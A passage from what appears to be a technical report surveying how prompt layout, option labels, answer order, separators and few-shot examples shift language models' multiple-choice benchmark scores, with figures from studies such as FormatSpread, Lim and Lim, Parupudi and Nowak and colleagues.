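Testing 320 templates on 2,500 questions each would require a model to answer 800,000 prompts. FormatSpread avoids most of this work with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many candidates. It keeps a probability distribution over each template's true accuracy. After S correct answers to N questions, this distribution is Beta(α + S, β + N − S), where α and β express the initial guess. FormatSpread draws one value at random from each distribution, tests the template with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that template's distribution. Promising templates therefore get more questions. It uses half of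 its trials to find the best template and half to find the worst. In this example, 5% of the 800,000 prompts are enough to estimate the spread to within 2 points.

Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. The prompts contained one or five solved examples, which stayed the same while the layout changed. The median spread in scores across ten random templates per task was 7.5 points. The abstract reports a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.

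### What the 76 points mean

The 76-point spread is the most extreme result from many combinations of task, model and template, so evaluators shouldn't treat it as typical. The spread also grows as more templates are tested. Going from 10 to 20 templates raises it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 templates, LLaMA-2-70B had a maximum spread of 87.6 points and a median of 17.1. The standard deviation is more stable because a single bad template affects it less. Over 500 templates, it was about 4 points for the median task.

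The largest score differences between templates usually mean that one template has disrupted how the model answers. In one task, the model had to sort passages by the type of stereotype they concern (gender, profession, race or religion). Its accuracy was 4.3% with the fields "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would give 25%, so 4.3% means that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

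Those scores came from comparing the probabilities of the valid answers. The result reversed when Sclar and colleagues instead let the model write and checked whether its output began with the right answer. With the same two templates, accuracy was 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. Written answers also generally gave larger spreads, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. Often the model had not written any of the valid answers. For the two Falcon-7B models, the share of valid outputs correlated with accuracy at 0.93 or above across tasks and templates. An evaluator who sees a sudden drop in accuracy after a punctuation change should check this share first.

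No layout is best for every model. If one template beats another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also does so on LLaMA-2-13B 57.5% of the time and on Falcon-7B 55.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using the same template for every model may therefore be unfair, because it may suit one of them better than the others. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one template, there was a 14% probability that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with a different template.

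Improving a template step by step doesn't work well. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what random ordering would produce. Separators and the type of label had the clearest individual effects, while capitalization and the brackets around labels had no consistent effect.

### Rewording the instruction

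In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of instructions, which FormatSpread keeps fixed. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 per task for LMentry, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. They tested up to 16 instruction-tuned models with every paraphrase.

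To see whether the paraphrases rank the models alike, they computed Kendall's W for each task:

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all paraphrases, and R̄ is the average of these sums. If every paraphrase gives the same ranking, the sums are far apart and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are nearly equal and W is close to 0.

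W, which measures how closely the model rankings from different paraphrases agree, was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. For BIG-bench Hard, Mizrahi and colleagues left out the smallest models and added an example of the required answer format to every prompt, which they did only for that benchmark. These choices may explain the higher agreement.

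Small wording changes can have opposite effects on closely related models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

The most dramatic reversals are probably partly due to chance. Each paraphrase had only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and models of similar strength will often swap places by chance. T0pp's fall comes from the pair of paraphrases with the most different results, out of about 15,000 possible pairs for a typical task. W is better evidence because it uses all the paraphrases, although sampling noise lowers it too. The models are also old, and word puzzles such as writing a word without the letter "l" are quite different from ARC questions.

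### Letters, digits and Roman numerals

Option labels can matter more than the punctuation around them. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models the MMLU exam questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. The prompt began with an instruction such as "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." They also tested 17 of the models without this instruction. For seven of those models, the table gives accuracy with the instruction, followed by the change in points after its removal.

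| Model | Letters | Digits | Roman | Letters, change | Digits, change | Roman, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 17.9 | 56.7 | 0.8 | +14.6 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 | −32.5 | −1.2 | −41.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9 | 79.6 | 78.7 | −6.3 | −1.8 | −26.2 |
| Llama 8B | 29.1 | 65.4 | 2.9 | −9.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5 | 80.6 | 8.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
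| Phi-3 14B | 0.0 | 63.6 | 0.0 | +0.9 | −6.6 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 71.1 | 72.3 | 71.6 | −36.0 | −0.8 | −34.0 |
| Average of all models tested | 42.2 | 63.1 | 32.6 | −5.7 | −1.9 | −10.8 |

Changing the option labels from digits to letters can lower a model's score without changing what it knows, as happened with Phi-3 14B. Lim and Lim tested different labels on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and counted a reply as correct only if it consisted of exactly the right label. On average, 98.8% of replies were valid labels when the prompt used digits, 51.2% when it used letters, and 44.1% when it used Roman numerals. Many models answered with a digit although the instruction asked for a letter.

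Llama 8B gave a valid letter on 15.0% of the MMLU-Pro questions and the correct letter on 8.4%, so a little over half of its valid letters were right. With digits, nearly all its replies were valid and 39.4% were right. The model may have given valid letters mainly on easier questions, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it gives no sign that letters made the model worse at choosing. Lim and Lim conclude that these models fail to follow very simple instructions. Their results support this, at least for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, as all of theirs were, but they don't show that a model knows less about anatomy when the options have letters.

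Lim and Lim also ran a control in which they left the options blank and kept only the labels. A model that always replies with one of the four labels should still be right about 25% of the time by chance. Average accuracy was 23.3% with digits but only 13.9% with letters, so the invalid replies can be detected from the score alone.

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, found that digits are the less safe choice of option label. He tested 12 open instruction-tuned models on 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The results below are for gemma4-31b, the strongest model in his standard setup, with one order of the options. The last score is an upper limit derived from the scores of the two leading models.

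| Labels | End of the prompt | Accuracy of gemma4-31b |
|---|---|---|
| A. | "Answer with the letter only:" | 88.3 |
| (A) | "The correct option is" | 82.0 |
| A) | "Your choice:" | 74.2 |
| 1. | "Answer (1-4):" | at most 52.5 |

With digits, the smaller qwen3-14b ranked first in all six orders of the options that Parupudi tried. He attributes the change of winner to the labels, but the prompts also end differently, and only the first tells the model to write nothing except the label. Parupudi cut every reply off after eight tokens and counted it as wrong if it contained no recognisable label, so a model that began with a polite sentence could be marked wrong before it reached the digit. He recorded how often this happened but did not separate these replies from wrong choices in his results. Until someone separates them, we can't tell from the two studies whether letters or digits are better.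 Both show that the same model can gain or lose more than 30 points when the label and the words around it change.

### A favourite place or a favourite letter

A model may also choose an option because of its position in the list. This is usually hard to distinguish from a preference for a letter, because the first option is normally labelled A. An evaluator can separate the two by moving the options and the labels independently. The invented example below uses the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" One model always chooses the first option, another always chooses the option labelled A, and a third always chooses the correct answer.

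| List in the prompt | Always first | Always A | Knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mars, B. Venus, C. Mercury, D. Saturn | Mars | Mars | Mercury |
| A. Mercury, B. Saturn, C. Mars, D. Venus | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| C. Venus, A. Saturn, D. Mercury, B. Mars | Venus | Saturn | Mercury |

Moving only the options, as in the second row, shows that the first two models ignore the content, but not whether each prefers a label or a place, because they still give the same answer. Their answers differ only in the third row, where the labels are out of order. Robinson and colleagues presented questions in all 24 orders but kept A at the top throughout, so their test measured the two preferences together. Replacing all the labels with the same symbol also separates the preferences, since only a preference for a place can then remain.

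Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with what they called an answer-moving attack. They moved the correct answer to the same position in every question, which changed accuracy substantially, according to Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) in *ABCD*. A model that favours A scores higher when every correct answer is A than when every correct answer is D. Nowak and colleagues also describe a follow-up in which Zhou and colleagues replaced the letters with emoji, which lowered accuracy more than shuffling the options did. Unfamiliar labels could lower accuracy even in a model with no bias towards any letter, by making it harder to connect a label with an option.

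Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) linked sensitivity to option order with uncertainty. According to Parupudi's summary of their work, this sensitivity occurs on questions where the model is uncertain between its top options. A slight preference for one position can decide such a question but can't overturn a confident answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an earlier study, apparently Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's, in which reordering the options changed accuracy by between 13% and 75% depending on the benchmark. The upper end of that range, like the 76 points from FormatSpread, is an unusually bad case.

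Recent models' total scores can change very little when the answer options are reordered. With the plain letter template, gemma4-31b scored between 87.3% and 88.6% across Parupudi's six option orders. A model with a stable total may still favour one position. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, a model that favours the first gains on some questions and loses on others, and much of the effect cancels out.

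Parupudi's TruthfulQA data accidentally lacked this balance. His program put the correct answer first in every question, and his standard setup kept that order. Llama3.2-3b, the weakest model, scored 19 points higher with this order than when the correct answer came last, while ten of the other models, a majority, scored lower. An evaluator can avoid this problem by checking how often each letter is the correct answer before running anything.

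The order of the options can also interfere with tests of other layout choices. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, therefore rotates the options through the positions while it varies the layout. Its 48 templates cover all combinations of four sets of labels, four ways of separating a label from its option and three ways of separating the options from each other.

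### Dashes instead of letters

Nowak and colleagues propose removing the letters. They put a plain dash before every option, ask the language model to reason and then repeat its chosen option word for word, and use a small embedding model to find the closest option. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, so the match still works if the language model changes a word or two. Unlike the cloze format, this method shows the language model all the options and doesn't need any probabilities.

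They first demonstrated the problem with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four meaningless options, one of which is randomly marked as correct, so guessing should score about 25%. The prompt contained five solved examples, and the answer-moving attack put the correct answers to the examples and the test question in the same position. When the options were labelled with letters, gpt-oss-20b averaged 95.4% and no model averaged below 40%, because the models had picked up the pattern in the examples. When dashes replaced the letters and the models had to give the full answer, gpt-oss-20b fell to 54.0% and 8 of the 13 models scored close to 25%.

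On real benchmarks, Nowak and colleagues compared the variance of a model's accuracy over the different answer positions:

variance ratio = variance with dashes and full answers ÷ variance with letters

A ratio below 1 means the new method is more stable. The geometric mean over all models and benchmarks was 0.33. It was 0.11 on CommonsenseQA and 0.33 on ARC, but 0.99 on MMLU-Pro, where the method brought no improvement. Six of the models scored as follows on CommonsenseQA. The ranges include the original order and all the moved ones.

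| Model | Letters, original order | Letters, range | Dashes, original order | Dashes, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 83.3–87.0 | 83.2 | 82.2–84.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.7 | 80.7–85.5 | 81.9 | 81.6–83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6 | 74.8–80.0 | 75.5 | 72.0–79.7 |
| Phi-4 | 83.1 | 82.9–87.1 | 78.0 | 77.9–80.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.3 | 74.3–88.5 | 72.2 | 70.8–74.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 63.9 | 63.9–94.4 | 72.7 | 72.7–75.2 |

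Nemotron-3-Nano scored 94.4% on prompts in which all five examples had their answer in the same position as the test question's answer, so the score doesn't mean that the model is excellent at common sense. Few evaluators would write such a prompt by accident, so the threefold improvement overstates how much the method would help on an ordinary test. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the examples were left unchanged. The ratio was 0.49, and the variance fell for 9 of the 13 models.

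The same problem distorts the measured loss of accuracy, because the attack inflates the average score with letters and makes the new method look worse than it is. In the original order, the new method raised the average over the 13 models from 73.5% to 74.0% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 89.1% to 88.4% on ARC and from 55.4% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. Some models lost more, such as Phi-4, which dropped about 5 points on CommonsenseQA. The new method took about 3% more computing time in the one case that Nowak and colleagues measured, Gemma-3-12B on CommonsenseQA.

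Replacing option letters with dashes doesn't remove a model's preference for certain answer positions, and Nowak and colleagues don't claim that it does. On MMLU-Pro with lettered options, Phi-4 scored 58.5% with the answers in their original order and 43.2% on average when the researchers moved them. With dashes it scored 52.8% and 39.6%, so the gap only shrank from 15.3 to 13.2 percentage points. Evaluators who worry mainly about order can address this more directly by asking each question in several orders, though that multiplies the computation needed.

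### Do larger models and instruction tuning help?

Size helps with the order of the options but not reliably with the template. Parupudi counted the questions that a model answered correctly in his standard setup, in all six orders, and with all four templates that ask for a written label:

| Model | Standard setup | All six orders | All four templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7 | 29.4 | 31.6 |
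| llama3.1-8b | 64.1 | 43.4 | 39.1 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2 | 68.9 | 44.2 |
| gemma4-31b | 88.0 | 80.3 | 41.2 |

If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly in every order, the smallest model loses almost half its correct answers, and gemma4-31b loses less than a tenth. This fits the idea that order decides questions on which a model is unsure, since a stronger model is unsure less often. But if the model has to be correct with every template, gemma4-31b loses more than half its correct answers and ends up barely ahead of llama3.1-8b. A stronger model's correct answers still don't count if the scoring program can't parse them.

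Lim and Lim's results are just as uneven. Among the Qwen models, the gap between the best and worst label type on MMLU fell from 55.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.9 at 7 billion and 1.2 at 32 billion. But Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap of all, 72.2 points, while Llama 1B's was only 5.2. (They tested the models of 70 billion parameters and more on only 5% of the questions, but sampling error can't explain a gap of that size.) Newer versions of a model can also score higher at the same size, as three successive versions of Mistral 7B did with letter labels (25.7%, 43.0% and 56.6%).

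Evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests in many different forms, makes scores less sensitive to option labels. Lim and Lim compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, once without examples and once with three. Tuning raised average accuracy in 9 of the 10 comparisons but narrowed the gap between label types in only 5. For Qwen 14B without examples, tuning added 30.3 points with Roman numerals and 1.0 with digits, which made accuracy much more consistent across labels. For Llama 8B, it added 8.1 points with digits and only 2.0 with Roman numerals, so the gap grew.

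Sclar and colleagues also found large spreads in both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The better of two templates was the same for both models 61.1% of the time, so a template chosen on the base model is not a safe choice for the tuned one. GPT-3.5, the only proprietary model in their study, had a smaller median spread than LLaMA-2-70B (6.4 points over 320 templates, against 17.1), although its spread reached 56.2 points on one task. GPT-3.5 was scored on whether its output began with the right answer. This method usually produces larger spreads, so it probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5's median spread was smaller.

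### Recent models

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that layout no longer matters much. They gave seven instruction-tuned models the ARC-Challenge questions in 12 templates with different wording and labels. When they compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When they let the model write its answer and had an LLM judge compare it with the correct one, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. This method also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

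The proprietary models were similarly steady. These are their averages and standard deviations over the 12 templates, in percent and points, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.2 | 0.4 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way evaluators read answers, which is consistent with the invalid labels in Lim and Lim's study and the cut-off replies in Parupudi's. But in Hua and colleagues' second test, the models wrote their own answers and the judge was also more tolerant, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed. Some sensitivity also remained. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions, 7 were right with some templates and wrong with others. The models were also so close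 to a perfect score on ARC-Challenge that layout had little room to affect their scores.

Layout seems to matter most when a model is close to its limit, just as the order of options matters most when a model's confidence in its answer is low. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models on facts from a long invented text, presented as markdown (plain text with simple symbols for headings and lists), unmarked lines, prose or tables. Up to about 64,000 tokens, the models recalled nearly every fact in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between layouts, and no layout was consistently best. However, this task tests memory, so it provides little direct evidence about multiple-choice questions.

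On the benchmarks in this report, these studies test models that are some way behind the best. None varies the layout of ARC or CommonsenseQA for a proprietary model newer than GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025. The open models Parupudi tested are more recent, but he gave them no solved examples and did not let them reason before answering. None of the studies compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a recent frontier model, and none changes the layout of HotpotQA.

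## Choosing the few-shot examples

How much the choice of few-shot examples matters depends on what the model gets from them.

### What an example can convey

A solved ARC question that ends in "Answer: A" shows a model that the task is to answer questions with a single letter from A to D and no explanation. It may also teach the model a new fact, such as which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed.

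Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested which features of the examples matter by corrupting one feature at a time. They used six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the answer in every example with a random choice from the permitted answers, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, and by 1.7 on average on multiple-choice tasks. In a smaller test that included ARC and CommonsenseQA, the open model GPT-J kept 97% of the gain from having examples even when every answer in them was wrong.

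Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the answer directly. Leaving out either the questions or the answers gave scores about as low as giving no examples, or lower. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the form of the task and the range of possible answers, while the knowledge needed to answer comes from training.

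The effect of wrong labels was much larger on some datasets than on average. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that GPT-J's accuracy on a hate-speech dataset differed by about 80 points between examples with only correct labels and examples with only wrong ones. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. Wrong labels lowered accuracy least on tasks that the model could hardly do anyway, so some of the apparent robustness came from models that were learning little from any examples.

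The answers given in the examples also affect larger models more. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, so that a positive film review was labelled negative. With every label swapped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it had mostly adopted the reversed labels. The swap had little effect on small models, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that small models cannot adopt swapped labels. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow swapped labels, but better at learning arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar".

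So a capable model can learn something new from examples. The models that picked up the answer pattern in Nowak and colleagues' nonsense questions did this too. Models can learn little this way on ARC or CommonsenseQA, because an example about friction doesn't help with a question about Earth's core. The examples there mostly show what form the answer should take. An evaluator should still check that the answers in the examples are right, since a strong model may imitate a mistake that a weak one would ignore.

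### How many examples

Hugging Face's leaderboard used 25 examples for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences. MMLU came with a fixed set of 5 examples, which most evaluators have kept. Gu and colleagues chose 5, partly to save computation and partly because earlier analyses had found little benefit from more.

Published scores for ARC-Challenge support them. Meta used 25 examples with lettered options, and OLMES has lettered results with five:

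| Model | 25 examples (Meta) | 5 examples (OLMES) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The differences are about a point or less, although the two groups also used different examples. Min and colleagues found that four examples clearly improved scores and that using more than eight added little. They suggest that a model can recognise the form of a task from a few examples but would need many more to learn which answers go with which questions.

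The first example usually makes the most difference to scores, and also does the most to narrow the gap between the lettered and cloze formats. But it can also lower accuracy. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3's average accuracy on DBPedia, which asks for one of 14 topics, fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. The model often repeated the topic of the single example.

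### Frequent and recent answers

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured answers that occurred often in the examples or near the end of the prompt. They tested this on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model has to label as positive or negative. When the prompt contained three positive examples followed by a negative one, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, so the last label had more effect than the most frequent one.

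The same thing happened when the model had to supply a fact. With four examples in the prompt, half of its answers repeated one of the example answers, although one of those was correct only a quarter of the time. The model also tended to answer with words that are common in ordinary text. On DBPedia it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both topics were equally frequent.

With lettered options, the simplest precaution is to balance the correct answers across the letters, as Gu and colleagues do. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because five examples can't be split evenly over four letters and one letter is always the answer to the last example.

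Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to measure the bias and divide it out, which they call contextual calibration. The evaluator keeps the examples but replaces the test question with something meaningless, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then find every answer equally probable. With one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". The evaluator divides the probability of each answer to a real question by its probability for the meaningless one, and takes the largest result:

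calibrated score of answer a = P(a | examples, question) ÷ P(a | examples, "N/A")

Here is an invented case, using the earlier question about Earth's core, to which the right answer is B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability for the real question | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated score | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

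Without calibration, the model answers D. But D was just as probable when the prompt had no question, so adding the question didn't raise its probability, whereas it made B 1.75 times as probable. Calibration uses the same idea as PMI in the cloze format, except that the evaluator keeps the examples in the prompt when measuring the bias.

To calibrate the model, Zhao and colleagues averaged its probabilities over three meaningless inputs, one of them an empty string. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it applies the same adjustment to every question, so it can't correct a bias that varies between questions.

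### The order of the examples

Recency is one reason the same examples can give different scores in a different order. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy with one set of four SST-2 examples ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending on the order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes and found similar swings. In most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly everything the same label. Calibration raised the average score, but the differences between orders stayed large, as they did when more examples were added.

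A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was only 0.05. This is weak evidence, though, because the larger model's SST-2 scores hardly varied with order, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Order still affected the larger model's scores on Subj, which separates opinions from factual statements. The standard deviation there was 7.3 points.

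More recent models' scores vary less with the choice and order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. They used the same 500 test questions every time, so the differences can't come from which questions were drawn. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. On MMLU the figures were 1.7 and 2.1. GPT-5 Nano's scores varied at least as much as those of many of the small open models, with standard deviations of 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for the choice of examples.

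Two evaluators who each draw their own examples at random can therefore easily get MMLU scores 3 points apart for the same model. Using the same examples in the same order removes this source of variation, but those examples may suit one model better than another, as a fixed template may.

An evaluator can also search for a good order. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on separate practice questions, and the winner came close to the best possible order on the test questions. However, the best order for one mathematics benchmark was only average on another. Lu and colleagues avoided the need for labelled practice questions by having the model write its own test inputs, then choosing orders that spread its predictions evenly over the labels. This raised the largest GPT-2 model's score on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. Such a search is useful to someone building an application, but in a comparison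 it favours any model that gets more searching than the others.

### The character between two examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only what stands between one example and the next. They tried 30 separators, namely the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. With an ampersand, a prompt looks roughly like this:

```
Question: [solved question with its options]
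Answer:A&Question: [question to be answered, with its options]
Answer:
```

They tested four instruction-tuned open models with lm-evaluation-harness, putting the examples and the question into a single user message. The table gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy over the 30 separators:

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7–52.0 | 22.3–51.4 | 41.9–47.7 |
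| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8–60.2 | 65.0–81.4 | 59.2–69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1–65.0 | 77.6–82.6 | 47.0–48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2–80.2 | 35.0–74.9 | 67.2–69.8 |

The "±23%" in the abstract is the full difference between the lowest and highest MMLU scores, not a margin on either side.

Scores on ARC-Challenge vary much less than scores on the other two benchmarks, probably because of the answer format. Llama-3.1-70B's ARC-Challenge scores are close to Borchmann's cloze result for the same model and far below his lettered one. If ARC-Challenge was scored by option text and the other two by letter, the separator mainly interferes with choosing a letter.

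Much of the range comes from a few separators. Gemma-2-9B scores between 79.0% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with every separator except the question mark, which gives 65.0%. Su and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on MMLU, where its score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign, a difference of 45.6 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o's score also depended on extracting a letter from written text. The program's original extraction rule had failed, so Su and colleagues wrote their own, and some of the errors with the question mark may be correct answers that the new rule missed.

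Su and colleagues also claim that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but in their full MMLU results, Llama-3.1-8B never leads when the three smaller models use the same separator. Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the separators and Gemma-2-9B with five, including the line break.

The published instructions for repeating the tests also remove the space between "Answer:" and the letter, which is unusual. They do this for every separator, so the missing space can't by itself cause the differences between separators, but it may have made the models more prone to errors. Llama-3.1-8B's best CommonsenseQA score in these tests is about 24 points below the score Nowak and colleagues got for the same model with lettered options.

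To explain the swings, Su and colleagues used a task in which the model looks up a key in a list and gives the value beside it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They removed parts of the prompt to estimate how strongly each part influenced the model, and found that the correct key's influence was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. They conclude that a good separator directs the model's attention to the relevant text. This is plausible for a lookup task, where the answer is in the list, but the result is weaker evidence about MMLU, where the examples don't contain the answer.

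Their main remedy is to name the separator in an opening line, which says that the prompt contains multiple-choice questions with answers, "separated by" the character in question. This raised the average over all separators:

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 → 42.7 | 29.9 → 57.8 | 44.2 → 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 63.9 | 81.7 → 83.1 | 48.1 → 51.5 |
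| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 → 76.5 | 52.2 → 77.8 | 68.7 → 70.2 |

The large gains on CommonsenseQA may come from describing the kind of text in the prompt rather than from naming the separator. The new line did both, and the CommonsenseQA prompt apparently had no introduction before, whereas on MMLU the line replaced an existing one. Adding the line also doesn't reliably make scores steadier. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's range grew from 29 points to 46, while Llama-3.1-70B's shrank from 40 to 18.

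Su and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on conversations with randomly varied separators, and report that it didn't help. There was little room for improvement, because after ordinary fine-tuning the same model's MMLU scores stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% across all 30 separators. The paper lists no scores from before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning made the scores stable or they already were.

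Su and colleagues recommend the line break or the exclamation mark for evaluators who don't want to test separators between examples. The line break is the safer convention because most templates already use it. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU scores with these two separators still differ, at 52.5% and 65.0%.

### Models that can do without examples

Base models have the clearest need for examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on a new base model, still uses five for most benchmarks. An instruction-tuned model can follow a written instruction for the task, so examples add less.

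Few-shot examples can help a great deal when the instruction leaves the form of the answer unclear. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 open models, prompted through their chat templates, on two classification tasks in Ukrainian. For the ten models that produced usable answers, examples added an average of 24 points when the task was to name the topic of a text, but only 3.4 when it was to predict the outcome of a court case. Mistral 7B rose from 6.9% to 54.4% on topics. Guessing among the seven topics would give about 14%, so without examples the model was probably failing to give valid labels. Seeing the valid labels helps less on the court cases if a model can't predict the outcome.

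Ovcharov also says that few-shot examples harm Llama 3.3 70B. Its score fell from 58.3% to 55.9% on topics, a difference of five texts out of 204, and by one point on court cases. Neither drop is statistically significant.

On reasoning problems, examples may no longer help strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that giving eight worked examples was usually no better than giving none, and that the examples mainly changed the form of the output. Such changes in form can lower scores. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples lowered scores in mathematics and science but raised most models' scores in question answering and summarisation. The mathematics and science examples gave only the answers, which probably led the models to skip the reasoning. ARC's short solved questions could have the same effect on a model that would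 normally reason before answering.

Showing the reasoning doesn't necessarily solve this. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The examples came with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the researchers picked the ones most similar to each test question. The scores fell anyway:

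| Benchmark | Drop with 1 example | Drop with 3 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | about 6–16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1–5 points | 4–8 points |

The models copied steps that didn't fit the new problem. In one case, both the example and the test question were about the digits 1 to 8. The model copied the example's step of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, although the test question was about divisibility by 22. Choosing very similar examples makes such mistakes more likely, so a fixed set of unrelated examples may cause fewer of them. DeepSeek tests its reasoning models without examples, and Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's guide advises against prompts that spell out the reasoning.

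Some recent base models now resemble reasoning models in this respect, because their developers include worked reasoning in the training text. Yandex found that longer solutions in the examples generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but that on harder problems examples could limit how long a model reasons. It therefore leaves them out there. Its results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, show how much this can change a comparison:

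| Base model | 1 example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
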